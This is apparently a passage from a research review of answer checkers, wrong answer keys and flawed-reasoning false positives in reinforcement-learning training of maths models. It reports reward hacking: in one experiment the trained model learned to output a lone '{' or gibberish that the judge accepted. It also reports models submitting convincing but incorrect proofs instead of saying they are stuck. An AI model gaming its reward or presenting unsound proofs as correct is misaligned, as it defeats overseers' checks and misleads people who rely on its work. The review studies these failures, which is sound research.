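On every dataset, at least 98% of the answers the checkers accepted were correct, a percentage known as *precision*. Verl, which mostly compares strings, had the lowest recall throughout. Recall was also lower for answers written by stronger models, which Huang and colleagues attribute to complex problems that only those models can solve.

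Xu and colleagues report an error rate that looks much higher, but it is a share of the rejected answers, while recall is a share of the correct ones. Of 226,000 answers that Prime Verifier rejected, 38.5% were correct according to two language models that both had to agree. When the researchers checked 200 of these by hand, they found one mistake. To see how the two measures differ, suppose a model solves 800 of 1,000 problems. If the checker accepts 90% of the correct answers, a recall of 90%, and rejects all 200 wrong ones, then 80 of its 280 rejections, or 29%, are mistakes.

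Aggarwal and colleagues found that Math-Verify agreed with human annotators on only 5.95% of 168 answers. This figure doesn't estimate Math-Verify's usual error rate, because they chose answers on which it disagreed with another checker, OpenAI's o3 model, so one of the two had to be wrong every time. The precision and recall they report imply that Math-Verify accepted 93 of the 168 answers and that 88 of those were wrong. Rule-based checkers therefore do accept some wrong answers when the answers are complex mathematical objects.

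On the same 168 answers, o3 agreed with the annotators 94.05% of the time and GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, 95.24%. Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, agreed 92.26% of the time, and General-verifier, a 1.5B model trained specifically to compare answers, agreed 82.74% of the time.

Huang and colleagues gave their judges only the answers that Math-Verify had not accepted. On average across the four maths datasets, Qwen2.5-7B recovered 51% of the correct answers among them with 84% precision, while general-verifier recovered 86% with 90% precision. On Skywork-OR1, adding general-verifier after Math-Verify raised the whole system's recall from 87.7% to 97.6% and lowered its precision from 98.8% to 98.0%.

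Running the rules first also protects against judges that fail on easy answers. On DeepScaleR, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B accepted 77.4% of correct answers by itself and 96.8% when combined with Math-Verify.

### How checker errors affect training

In rejection sampling, a false rejection discards a usable trace, which the developer can often replace by sampling more. But if the checker always rejects a certain kind of answer, such as an inequality where the key is an interval, the training set will contain few examples of it.

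In GRPO, a false rejection can also push the model away from a correct answer. Suppose four of eight traces are correct but the checker accepts only two. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the two accepted traces get an advantage of about +1.7. The two correct traces that the checker rejected get about −0.6, the same as the wrong ones. If the checker rejects all four correct traces, all eight advantages are zero and the group adds no reward signal.

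Xu and colleagues measured this during training on hard problems. Early on, Prime Verifier found no correct answer among the eight traces for about 50% of problems. When language models re-checked the answers, that figure fell to 35%. The model being trained had therefore solved about 15% of the problems at least once but got no signal from them.

They also argue theoretically that false rejections slow learning. They measure the size of each training step by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model before and after the update, and prove that the step is larger with correct rewards. However, the proof assumes that the model trained on correct rewards has the higher success rate at every step, which is much of what one would want to show, so the training experiments are better evidence.

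Xu and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.5B model, TinyV, to recognise false rejections. It re-checks only the answers that Prime Verifier rejects, and adds about 6% overhead to training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 5,000 problems known to produce false rejections. With TinyV, its accuracy on a test with hard-to-check answers rose from 58.6% to 68.7%. On MATH it rose by only one point, from 72.4% to 73.4%, and on AMC competition problems it fell slightly. The choice of training problems favours TinyV, so the gain would probably be smaller on an ordinary dataset.

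Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on the whole DeepScaleR dataset. With Math-Verify alone, the model averaged 55.0% on six maths tests, and adding a 1.5B judge that had not been fine-tuned for the task raised this to 57.3%. Fine-tuning the judge improved its precision and recall on a fixed set of answers, but the best result with the improved judge was only 55.6%, and training later collapsed. After about 450 iterations, the rewards rose sharply while GPT-4o's assessment of the same answers got worse. The model had learned to submit a single character such as "{", or long stretches of gibberish, which the judge accepted. This is *reward hacking*, in which a model raises its reward by exploiting flaws in how the reward is calculated.

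A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers is therefore a poor guide to its performance in training, where the model being trained can search for the judge's weaknesses. Huang and colleagues had better results with xVerify-3B, which gives its verdict without first writing out its reasoning. Its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training.

Aggarwal and colleagues compared three checkers on two datasets. DeepScaleR has mostly numerical answers, while every answer in their own Principia Collection is a mathematical object. The table shows the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base after training, across tests with several kinds of answers. Its average before training was 13.3.

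| Checker used in training | DeepScaleR | Principia Collection |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify | 28.7 | 16.3 |
| General-verifier | 29.9 | 9.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 30.5 | 31.8 |

On DeepScaleR, the choice of checker made less than two points' difference. Huang and colleagues estimate that Math-Verify misses about 6% of correct answers there, and training seems to tolerate that well. On the Principia Collection, however, training with general-verifier made the model worse. Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that even a slightly imperfect checker can do serious damage.

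The error rate alone can't explain why general-verifier produced a worse model than Math-Verify, because it agreed with people far more often on the 168 disputed answers. Reward hacking is a plausible cause. The model's score on the AIME 2024 competition fell from 12.5% to 0.4%, and a few random errors are unlikely to cause a drop that large. General-verifier had also accepted 22.1% of the wrong answers with misleading openings in Huang and colleagues' tests. But the same judge can evidently help with a different set of problems, since it raised the average score from 58.7% to 60.6% when Huang and colleagues used it after Math-Verify to train on Skywork-OR1.

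All these experiments used reinforcement learning with real checkers, whose errors tend to affect particular kinds of answers, so they don't establish what percentage of random errors training could tolerate. Supervised fine-tuning on a single round of traces should be less vulnerable to reward hacking, because the model that writes the traces isn't learning from the checker's verdicts.

### When the key is wrong

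A better checker does not help if the key is wrong. Suppose the key to the fraction problem were 12 instead of 14. The answer filter would keep the trace with the late slip and discard the correct one. An equivalence judge would also have to reject "fourteen", since it doesn't mean 12. To correct the key, a judge would have to solve the problem itself, which is the job of a reference-free judge.

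The damage from a wrong answer in the key depends on how often the model gives the same answer. If it never does, the problem has no effect on GRPO training. If one trace in 16 does, training strongly reinforces that trace and makes the other 15, including any sound ones, less likely. Rejection sampling with a fixed target is more vulnerable, because a developer who samples until 40 traces match the key would end up with 40 wrong answers.

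Xu and colleagues found three wrong keys while looking for false rejections. Wrong keys are a greater risk when models supply them, as in the Principia Collection. Aggarwal and colleagues had GPT-OSS-120B write the problems and answer each one eight times. The same model then compared all 28 pairs of answers, because equivalent answers often looked different. The model sometimes judged one answer equivalent to a second and the second to a third, but not the first to the third, so the researchers added a rule to resolve such conflicts. An answer became the key if at least five of the eight attempts agreed on it.

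Training on these keys, with GPT-OSS-120B as the equivalence judge, raised Qwen3-4B-Base from 12.5% to 22.7% on AIME 2024, which has its own answer keys, so the keys used in training were evidently good enough to learn from. However, majority voting only removes errors that vary between attempts, so a wrong answer that GPT-OSS-120B gives in five of eight attempts becomes the key.

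## How often a correct answer rests on flawed reasoning

Even with a perfect checker and a correct answer key, an answer filter keeps some false positives. How many it keeps depends on how often the model reasons soundly and how easily a flawed trace can end in the right answer.

### The share of kept traces that are sound

Let p be the chance that a model writes a sound trace for a given problem. Let α be the chance that a sound trace ends in an answer the filter recognises as right, and β the same chance for an unsound trace. Over many attempts, a share pα is sound and passes, and a share (1 − p)β is unsound and passes. The filter keeps both kinds, so the share of kept traces that are sound is

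pα / (pα + (1 − p)β)

Traces that the filter keeps despite flawed reasoning are false positives. A sound trace reaches a correct answer, so α, the fraction of sound traces kept, would be 1 if checkers never rejected a correct answer. The fraction of flawed traces kept, β, depends mostly on the question.

Suppose a model reasons soundly in 30% of its attempts at a problem (p = 0.3), and the filter passes 90% of sound attempts (α = 0.9) and 20% of unsound ones (β = 0.2). Out of 1,000 attempts, 270 of the 300 sound ones pass, as do 140 of the 700 unsound ones. The filter keeps 410 attempts, of which 66% are sound. On a harder problem, p and β might both be 0.05, with α unchanged. On average, 45 sound attempts and 47.5 unsound ones would then pass out of every 1,000, so only 49% of the kept attempts would be sound.

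The filter improves the mix on both problems, from 30% sound to 66% and from 5% to 49%. The kept set for the harder problem is still dirtier, and the odds show why. The ratio of sound to unsound traces after filtering is

[p / (1 − p)] × (α / β)

β is a quarter as large for the harder problem as for the easier one, which makes the filter four times as selective. But p/(1 − p) is only about an eighth as large, so β would have to drop to about 0.025 for the harder problem to yield an equally clean set.

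Harder problems therefore leave a larger share of flawed traces in the kept set whenever β falls more slowly than the model's odds of reasoning soundly. This is likely for the hardest problems, because p can fall to zero while a lucky guess always remains possible. If the harder problem were a yes/no question with β = 0.5, only 9% of the kept traces would be sound.

### What graders find behind correct answers

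Measuring the share of false positives requires someone to read the traces. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected 3,400 solutions by twelve open models, half of them with correct final answers, and asked annotators with doctoral-level training in mathematics to find the earliest error in each. The annotators could consult a reference solution. Three annotators graded each solution, and if they disagreed, up to two more joined until three agreed.

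In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), four annotators graded solutions by two versions of a 4B Qwen3 model, one trained with an outcome reward and the other with a reward based on grading rubrics. The table gives, for each project, the percentage of solutions with correct answers in which annotators found flawed reasoning. The figures for Mang and colleagues combine the two versions.

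| Problems | Zheng and colleagues | Mang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 3.5 (7 of 200) | – |
| MATH | 18.8 (94 of 500) | 13.9 (44 of 316) |
| AMC 2023 | – | 45.3 (107 of 236) |
| AIME 2024 | – | 40.8 (29 of 71) |
| OlympiadBench | 32.2 (161 of 500) | 52.5 (124 of 236) |
| Omni-MATH | 51.8 (259 of 500) | – |

Both projects found far more false positives on competition problems than on easier ones. AMC problems had a slightly higher rate than the harder AIME problems (45% against 41%), but 71 AIME solutions are too few to show whether that difference is real.

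Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of solutions because no three annotators agreed on them. This probably lowered the rates of flawed reasoning they reported, because annotators had more trouble agreeing on flawed solutions. Among the solutions they kept, the first three annotators agreed on 95.9% of the sound ones from GSM8K but only 47.8% of the flawed ones from Omni-MATH.

An older audit found the same trend within one dataset. Lewkowycz and colleagues inspected one answer from the 62B version of their model Minerva to each of 100 random MATH questions, 20 from each difficulty level. They estimated that 8% of the model's correct answers on MATH were reached through flawed reasoning. The rate was below 5% at level 1, the easiest, and 30% at level 5, the hardest, though the level 5 figure is based on at most six flawed solutions.

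Difficulty also depends on the solver. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) groups problems by how often the model solved them before training, which is closer to p than a dataset's difficulty label is. GPT-5-mini scored the reasoning in attempts that reached the right answer, using 100 problems from each group. The scores were higher for problems the model solved often. In one attempt at a harder problem, the model began with a correct analysis, made serious mistakes in listing the cases, and still got the right answer.

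Wang and colleagues had people check solutions by six Llama and Qwen models and found that false positives became more common from MATH to harder datasets. On AIME problems, the general-purpose Llama-3.1-70B had a higher rate than the much smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, so a model's size is evidently a poor guide to how often solutions that pass a final-answer filter contain flawed reasoning. The Llama model skipped steps and made logical errors more often. In one case it wrote a seven-step plan that contained no calculation, then gave the answer, 245.

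### When answers are easy to guess

The highest rates come from *CHAMP*, a dataset with many guessable answers. Mao, Kim and Zhou (2024) collected its 270 problems from a well-known book on mathematical competitions, and turned many proof problems into questions with short answers that could be checked. For example, one original problem was to prove that n⁴ + 4ⁿ is never prime for integers n > 1. The new version is to find how many integers n from 1 to 99 make the expression prime. A model can find the answer, 1, by trying a few values, without the proof.

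The researchers marked the first wrong step in each solution themselves. The table shows their results, as percentages, for solutions written without hints, with 67 or 68 problems per model. The last two columns are calculated from the first two, assuming that every fully correct solution also has a correct answer.

| Model | Correct answer | Fully correct solution | False positives among correct answers | Flawed solutions with a correct answer (β) |
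|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 56.7 | 22.4 | 60 | 44 |
| GPT-4 | 54.4 | 17.6 | 68 | 45 |
| GPT-3.5 | 34.3 | 6.0 | 83 | 30 |
| PaLM 2 Medium | 19.1 | 1.5 | 92 | 18 |

Almost half of GPT-4's flawed solutions reached the right answer, which is less surprising given how well guessing works on this dataset. Mao and colleagues calculated that always giving the most common answer of the relevant type, such as "no" for a yes/no question, would score 33%. The stronger models also have a higher β than the weaker ones, perhaps because their flawed solutions are nearly right or because they guess better. Their kept sets are still cleaner here because p rises faster than β, but a stronger model won't always produce a cleaner set.

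Giving GPT-4 the relevant theorems and tricks as hints nearly doubled its share of fully correct solutions, from 17.6% to 33.8%, but barely changed its share of correct final answers, which went from 54.4% to 52.9%. A developer who checked only the answers would have concluded that the hints didn't help.

*Large Language Models and Mathematical Reasoning Failures* (2025) reports a much lower rate, but as a share of all responses, including those with wrong answers. In a hand check of several models on 50 problems, 21 responses (5%) had a right answer and a wrong solution. Many of these came from questions that ask whether something is possible, where the model answered "no" for the wrong reason. Counting only right answers, 4 of 4 from Mixtral-8x7B, 3 of 17 from GPT-4o and 2 of 32 from o1-preview had wrong solutions.

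### Rare successes among many attempts

Researchers often report *pass@N*, the share of problems for which at least one of N attempts has the correct final answer. *Verified pass@N* also requires the reasoning in that attempt to be sound. The difference between the two can become large as N increases, because each attempt is another chance to reach the right answer by luck. Suppose a model never reasons soundly about a problem, but 1% of its attempts end in the right answer. In 256 attempts, its chance of at least one correct answer is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 92%, but its chance of a sound solution is zero.

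Lewkowycz and colleagues looked for this effect in the 62B Minerva model, which reached the correct answer to 84.5% of MATH problems at least once in 256 attempts. For about 2,000 problems, the model's most common answer was wrong but at least one attempt gave the correct answer. In 270 of these cases, exactly one attempt did. The researchers expected false positives to be most frequent among those 270 and inspected 25 of them by hand.

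They estimated a false-positive rate of roughly 30%, but their own breakdown of 25 solutions supports figures from 24% to 56%. Two solutions depended on a diagram that the model would have had to read from drawing code, four used a clearly wrong method, and four had the right idea but contained a minor mistake. They label all three groups as false positives, which gives a rate of 40%, or 24% without the minor mistakes. Another four solutions skipped steps, and counting these along with all three groups would raise the rate to 56%. The remaining 11 were fine.

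Even the category of skipped steps may be too generous. One example the researchers put there is the product

sin(arcsin 0.4 + arcsin 0.5) × sin(arcsin 0.5 − arcsin 0.4)

Minerva added and subtracted the numbers inside the arcsines, which turned the product into 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. This rule is false, since the two factors are really about 0.805 and 0.112. Their product is still 0.09 because sin(x + y) × sin(x − y) always equals (sin x + sin y) × (sin x − sin y). A grader can easily miss this error because it always gives the right answer for products of this form.

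Lewkowycz and colleagues applied the 30% estimate to every problem that the model answered correctly in only a minority of its attempts. They concluded that it had solved more than 68% of MATH with sound reasoning at least once. This figure is cautious, because the model reached the correct answer to most of those problems more than once in 256 attempts.

Wang and colleagues found that false positives affected pass@N more than the other measures they tried. They compared pass@N with best-of-N, in which a reward model picks one of the N attempts. On AIME problems, automatic scoring made it look as if Qwen2.5-Math-72B had found many more right answers than the reward model picked out. Much of that difference disappeared after people removed the false positives. Drawing more samples or searching step by step with a reward model didn't get rid of false positives.

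The gap can be even wider with a thousand attempts. Mang and colleagues studied an outcome-trained 4B model whose pass@1024 on AIME 2024 was about 58%, but its verified pass@1024, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the grader, was 26.7%.

### Six types of false positive

Mang and colleagues categorised the flaws using 170 problems, with four solutions to each from their outcome-trained model. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the list of categories, and the annotators checked and revised it while grading the solutions. The examples in the table are simplified illustrations from the paper.

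| Type | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Inductive overgeneralisation | Checks that n² + n is even for n = 1, 2 and 3, and concludes that it is even for every n | 21 |
| Outcome irrelevance | Finds x = −5 instead of x = 5, but the question asks for \|x\| | 15 |
| Neglected preconditions | Divides by x without checking that x isn't zero, and the solution is x = 2 | 34 |
| Unverified assumptions | Assumes that a triangle is equilateral, which turns out to be the case with the largest area | 18 |
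| Numerical coincidence | Simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the sixes | 22 |
| Miracle steps | Writes several confused steps and then x = 1003, the right answer, without deriving it | 21 |

Some types of flawed reasoning would do much more harm in a training set than others. Dividing by x without ruling out zero leaves a gap, but the rest of the algebra can be sound. Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4 is an invalid method that fails for almost every other fraction. Neglected preconditions and outcome irrelevance make up 49 of the 131 cases. A lenient grader might pass many of these, which could lower an audit's false-positive rate by up to about a third without any change in the model.

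The format of a question can also make a wrong result match the correct final answer. AIME answers are integers, so a problem about a probability often asks for the sum of the numerator and denominator. In an example from Mang and colleagues, the correct probability is 7/22 and the flawed solution gets 9/20. Both sums are 29, so the solution passes.

In another case, the model had to undo six rounds of a geometric process to recover the starting point. It counted each of the three operations in a round as a full round, so it undid only two rounds. The answer was still correct because two rounds of this process return every point to its original position. The same method would have failed if the problem had asked for five rounds.

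### Why a model can reach an answer without deriving it

A miracle step suggests that the model had some access to the answer before it finished reasoning. Mang and colleagues tested this by making the model give only a final answer. They produced 64 candidate answers per problem using beam search, which keeps the most probable sequences of tokens as it generates. The right answer was among them for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the dataset. The figure was 83% for problems with miracle steps and 63% for problems with other types of false positive.

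Their preferred explanation is memorisation. The model's original training data may have included some of these competition problems with their answers, so that when its derivation fails, it outputs the memorised answer. They also consider three alternatives.

Blind guessing doesn't fit the results. An AIME answer is an integer from 0 to 999, so 64 different random guesses would include the right answer 6.4% of the time. OlympiadBench has an even wider range of answers, including formulas and functions, yet the model did about as well there as on the other datasets.

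The possibility that some of the problems were easy is harder to rule out. Mang and colleagues point out that the model solves less than 20% of competition problems per attempt, even when it reasons in full. But this is an average, and a solution can only contain a miracle step if its final answer is right, so the problems with miracle steps may well have been easier than most.

The remaining alternative is that the model estimates the answer from features of the problem. The candidate lists seem to favour this explanation over memorisation. They included 807, 808 and 810 for a problem whose answer is 809, and 480, 600, 900 and 1,200 for one whose answer is 540. The researchers take such lists as evidence of knowledge about the problem, which rules out naive guessing. But a model that had memorised the answer would presumably put it first, without listing near misses and round numbers.

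The difference between 83% and 63% is also weak evidence, because the taxonomy has only 21 miracle-step solutions and 20 percentage points of 21 is about four solutions. Mang and colleagues describe the link with memorisation as "correlational rather than causal".

Changing the numbers in a problem would be a better test, since a remembered answer would then be wrong. In 2022, Lewkowycz and colleagues took 20 MATH problems that Minerva had solved, changed the numbers in some and reworded others, and found no clear drop in accuracy. This is weak evidence about Qwen3-4B, a later model with different training data, but the same method would work for miracle steps.

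Memorised answers would mainly affect data built from well-known public problems, and developers could avoid them by using newly written problems. New problems won't help much if the model is instead good at estimating answers.

### Audits with models as graders

Human grading limits most of these audits to a few hundred solutions, so some researchers use language models to find the flaws. Wang and colleagues tested this on 453 solutions that people had already graded, and scored how well each model found the false positives by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-Math-72B did poorly, and GPT-4o was not satisfactory either.

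Later judges miss fewer flawed solutions, but they can also reject sound ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro missed only 9 of the 304 correct-answer solutions whose reasoning Mang and colleagues' annotators had judged flawed, but it also flagged 93 of the 555 they had judged sound. Overall, it flagged 45% of the correct-answer solutions, while the annotators flagged 35%.

*FAPO* (2025), which used Qwen3-32B as the judge, reports that 20% to 40% of correct-answer attempts by various models contained flawed reasoning before reinforcement learning began. The range is plausible compared with the human audits, but it calls for caution because a strict judge could have raised it by several percentage points.

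*Weak-to-Strong Elicitation via Mismatched Wrong Drafts* (2026) uses a more careful design. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 independently graded 239 correct-answer solutions to AIME problems, and neither was told which method had produced each solution. They used separate grades for flaws that the answer depends on and flaws that it doesn't, so a reader can distinguish a forgotten x ≠ 0 from a solution whose argument fails. A single false-positive rate doesn't show that difference. The two models' grades agreed on 228 of the solutions.

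False positives are sometimes uncommon. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) audits a model that learned to solve logic problems with a reward for the final answer only. The researchers sampled four attempts at each of 500 new problems and examined those with a correct answer. In 89.4% of them, the answer followed logically from statements the model had already established. At most 10.6% were false positives of this kind, because the audit also rejects valid arguments that skip a step or work by elimination. A second model, trained to imitate correct proofs, met the same standard in about 98% of cases.

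### Stronger and newer models

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test models that write long chains of thought, such as DeepSeek-R1. These models often correct their own mistakes, so their false-positive rates could be quite different.

Mang and colleagues did test reasoning models, on a set of 32 questions. Each model answered every question once, and people graded the solutions.

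| Model | Correct answers | False positives among them | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking | 29 | 4 | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 | 8 | 30% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet (thinking) | 26 | 11 | 42% |
| o4-mini | 25 | 12 | 48% |

These false-positive rates are probably higher than they would be on an ordinary set of questions. The researchers chose the 32 questions because their 4B model had reached the right answer to each at least once in 32 attempts, but only ever through flawed reasoning, so the set is full of questions with tempting shortcuts. The o4-mini figure is also less certain because that model tends to write very short solutions, and the annotators sometimes found it hard to tell whether it had made a mistake or just left something out.

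Many of the flaws were omissions. In a geometry question about two rectangles, all the models overlooked that four points on a line could come in different orders. In an algebra question, GPT-5 didn't consider that a denominator might be zero. Gemini and Claude noticed that a sequence of digits seemed to repeat and relied on the pattern without proving it.

Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *The Open Proof Corpus*, chose their problems without regard to such shortcuts. They asked models for full solutions to 112 competition problems with final answers and kept only the solutions whose answers were correct. Judges who had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or come close to qualifying then checked the proofs. When a correct proof was also required, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 8% of its final-answer accuracy and o3 lost almost 30%.

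Two judges graded about a tenth of the collection and agreed on 90.4% of those proofs. Dekoninck and colleagues estimate from this that each judge is wrong about 5% of the time. If judges wrongly fail 5% of sound proofs, that alone could account for more than half of Gemini's loss, but only a small part of o3's. Two leading models from the same year therefore differed widely in how often a correct answer came with a sound argument.

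The best evidence on models from 2026 comes from *IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025), a test that is still being updated. It has 77 research-level problems, and the mathematicians who wrote them grade the solutions. Many problems also have follow-up questions with definite answers. GPT-5.4 scored 75% on these, but completely solved only about 49% of the main problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro completely solved 46%, and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 each completely solved 32%.

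The difference between 75% and 49% isn't a false-positive rate, because the follow-up questions are easier than the original problems. One problem requires a formula for the number of graphs of a certain kind, valid for every g ≥ 2, while its follow-up questions require only the number when g is 3, 8 or 10,000. The models can run programs, so they can count the small cases directly and perhaps guess a pattern for the large one.

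The grades are also rough. Schmitt and colleagues had several mathematicians grade the same solutions from 0 to 3, and their scores were identical in 56.2% of cases and within one point of each other in 89.6%. Graders found fundamental misunderstandings of mathematical concepts in 10% of the solutions. They also noticed that the models almost never stated that they were stuck, and instead submitted a convincing but incorrect proof. On a question with a short answer, a model that does this will nearly always submit an answer, and some of those answers will match the key.

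## Whether rewarding correct answers makes reasoning sounder

An outcome reward gives a solution that reaches the right answer through flawed reasoning the same score as a sound one, so training on it could reinforce the flawed reasoning. But sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often, so training should favour it on average. The evidence suggests that both effects occur, and that their balance varies with how much the answer depends on the reasoning.

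### The case for yes

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, prove a theorem about GRPO, the algorithm that scores each trace relative to the others in its group. The theorem uses p, α and β from the soundness formula in the previous section, where p is the chance that a trace is sound, α is the chance that a sound trace earns the reward, and β is the chance that an unsound trace earns it.

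The proof assumes that α is greater than β, which Wen and colleagues justify by the strong sense of logic that models acquire from their original training text. It also assumes that the group is large enough for the mean and standard deviation of its rewards to be stable, and that those rewards are not all equal.

A sound trace earns α on average and an unsound one earns β, so the average reward over all traces is

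μ = pα + (1 − p)β

In a large group, the mean reward is close to μ and the standard deviation is close to a fixed value, σ. By the GRPO formula, the average advantage of a sound trace is then

(α − μ) / σ = (1 − p)(α − β) / σ

and that of an unsound trace is

(β − μ) / σ = −p(α − β) / σ

Since α is greater than β, the first is positive and the second is negative. Wen and colleagues conclude that updates make sound traces more likely on average and that p rises steadily during training.

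The algebra is correct, but the only fact about soundness it uses is that α is greater than β. The proof would work equally well for any other feature that tends to accompany right answers. Wen and colleagues themselves replace "sound" and "unsound" with "long" and "short" to offer an explanation of why DeepSeek-R1-Zero wrote longer and longer traces during training.

They also accept that the first assumption can fail, for example when a model has a mistaken habit that happens to produce the right answer. A wrong answer key also breaks the assumption, because sound traces then fail and some unsound ones may pass.

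### What happens to individual false positives

The theorem concerns average advantages. With the values from the previous section, p = 0.3, α = 0.9 and β = 0.2, the mean reward is 0.41 and the standard deviation is about 0.49. The average advantage is then about +1.0 for sound traces and −0.43 for unsound ones, as the theorem predicts. But GRPO computes each trace's advantage from that trace's own reward, not from the average reward of sound or unsound traces.

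| Trace | Share of attempts | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Sound, passes the answer check | 27% | +1.2 |
| Sound, fails the answer check | 3% | −0.83 |
| Unsound, passes (false positive) | 14% | +1.2 |
| Unsound, fails the answer check | 56% | −0.83 |

Unsound traces have a negative average only because most of them fail. Those that pass get the same +1.2 as a sound trace and make up about a third of the traces that training reinforces.

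Suppose training continued until the model no longer wrote traces with wrong answers, and the proportions among the remaining traces stayed the same. The share of sound traces would rise from 30% to 66%, the same share an answer filter would produce. But β would rise from 0.2 to 1, because every remaining unsound trace would reach the right answer. Every trace would then earn the same reward, so learning would stop with about a third of the traces still unsound. Wen and colleagues expect β to fall during training, but their proof doesn't show that it will.

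In *Beyond Correctness*, Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025) describe the same problem in terms of the average reward. If every sound trace passes, the average is p + (1 − p)β. A model can raise this average by reasoning soundly more often (raising p), or by reaching the right answer more often when its reasoning is unsound (raising β).

Training on many different problems can improve reasoning more than this example suggests, because a model learns general habits as well as individual traces. A varied set of problems should discourage a trick like crossing out the sixes in 16/64, which seldom works elsewhere. But rewarding correct answers does little to discourage dividing by x without checking for zero, because skipping the check rarely changes the answer.

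### Measuring soundness before and after training

Earlier experiments found that reinforcement learning improves a model's accuracy on the first attempt, but that with enough attempts the untrained model often catches up or even solves more problems. Some researchers had concluded that training only makes a model more likely to use solutions it could already find. Wen and colleagues suspected that the untrained model was catching up through correct answers reached by luck, which pass@K counts as successes.

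They therefore introduced *CoT-Pass@K*, which is verified pass@N under another name. If D of G attempts at a problem have both a right answer and sound reasoning, the estimate for that problem is

1 − C(G − D, K) / C(G, K)

where C(n, K) is the number of ways to choose K items from n. The fraction is the probability that K attempts, drawn at random from the G, include none of the D good ones.

The comparison used Qwen2.5-32B and DAPO-Qwen-32B, which is the same model after reinforcement learning. On AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, the original model caught up on pass@K as K grew, but it remained clearly behind on CoT-Pass@K for every K up to 1,024. The AIME 2025 result is stronger evidence because those problems appeared after the model's training-data cutoff, so it could not have memorised them.

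The other datasets gave weaker results. The difference was small on MATH-500 and AMC 2023, where the untrained model already found sound solutions within a few attempts. On Minerva, a dataset with many physics problems and free-form answers, the trained model did no better. Wen and colleagues suggest that this is because the model was trained only on maths problems with integer answers.

These results depend on a language model's judgement of the reasoning. An 8B DeepSeek model read each trace three times, and the researchers reported results for traces that passed at least one reading, a majority, or all three. They point out that repeated readings quickly reduce the chance of error, but this holds only if the errors are independent, and a model may well make the same mistake each time it reads a trace.

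Wen and colleagues checked difficult cases by hand and report that at least one of the three rules was right in every case. This is a weak test, because whenever the three readings disagree, the rule that requires one pass and the rule that requires three give opposite verdicts, so one of them must be right. Still, some of the flaws they show in the solutions are obvious. In one solution, the untrained model assumes that a rhombus is a square but still gets the right answer, 480.

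The judge's mistakes could bias the comparison in either direction. If the judge passed solutions that reached the right answer by luck, it would favour the untrained model, which seems to produce more of them. But its instructions count missing steps as flaws, so it may have failed some short but valid solutions. The gap on AIME is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

Wen and colleagues repeated the training to see when the improvement begins. The share of right-answer traces that the judge considered sound rose from the start of training to the end. After 180 steps, however, the model was getting almost every answer right on the easier training problems, while a substantial share of its traces still contained flaws. This resembles the calculation above, in which the reward signal runs out while flaws remain.

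Ye and colleagues also found evidence that reasoning improved. Their judge, Claude, found flawed reasoning in 26% of right-answer traces from Qwen2.5-Math-7B before reinforcement learning and in 8% after ordinary GRPO. The two figures come from separate audits and may not cover equally difficult problems, so the drop is only a rough estimate of the effect of training.

### When the model does not need its reasoning

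In these experiments, the model usually had to reason to find the answer. Yu and colleagues studied a wider range of tasks and asked whether the written reasoning affected the answer. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with outcome rewards on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection that includes geometry, logic puzzles and matrix operations. They measured two properties of the reasoning before and after training.

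The *causal importance of reasoning* (CIR) measures how much the model's answer depends on its trace. The researchers cut off a trace of T tokens after the first k and make the model answer immediately. Let pₖ be the probability it then gives to the answer it reached with the full trace, and p_T the probability with the full trace. The score is

CIR = (1/T) × [JS(p₁, p_T) + … + JS(p_T, p_T)]

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. CIR is close to zero if the model assigns 90% probability to its answer at both the start and the end of its trace, and high if that probability jumps from 5% to 95% only in the last few steps.

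The *sufficiency of reasoning* (SR) measures whether someone else could work out the answer from the trace. The researchers delete the answer from the trace, then ask GPT-4o-mini to answer using the trace, once with the original question and once without it. SR is 1 if the two answers agree and 0 otherwise. A vague trace such as "apply the operations in order" would usually score 0, because it leaves out the information in the question.

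Neither CIR nor SR tests whether the steps are valid. A model might know the answer from the start and still write a valid proof, in which case CIR would be low. A trace full of mistakes could have a high SR if the mistakes clearly lead to one answer. A low SR is more worrying than a low CIR, because a sound trace has to contain enough to establish its answer.

During training, CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR fell on 17. By the end, 18 tasks had a CIR below 0.1, meaning that cutting the reasoning short hardly affected the answer. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. SR fell on 63% of the tasks with smaller gains.

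Yu and colleagues then trained the model to answer without reasoning first. Accuracy was about 5 points higher without reasoning than with it on tasks where both CIR and SR had ended below 0.15, but 18 points lower on the other tasks. The model had evidently learned some tasks without using the reasoning it still wrote.

Wen and colleagues' theorem helps explain this. If a model can find the answer without its written reasoning, a careful trace and an empty one are about equally likely to end in the right answer. Then α and β are almost equal, the average advantages are close to zero, and training has little effect on soundness. The two papers therefore conflict less than their titles suggest.

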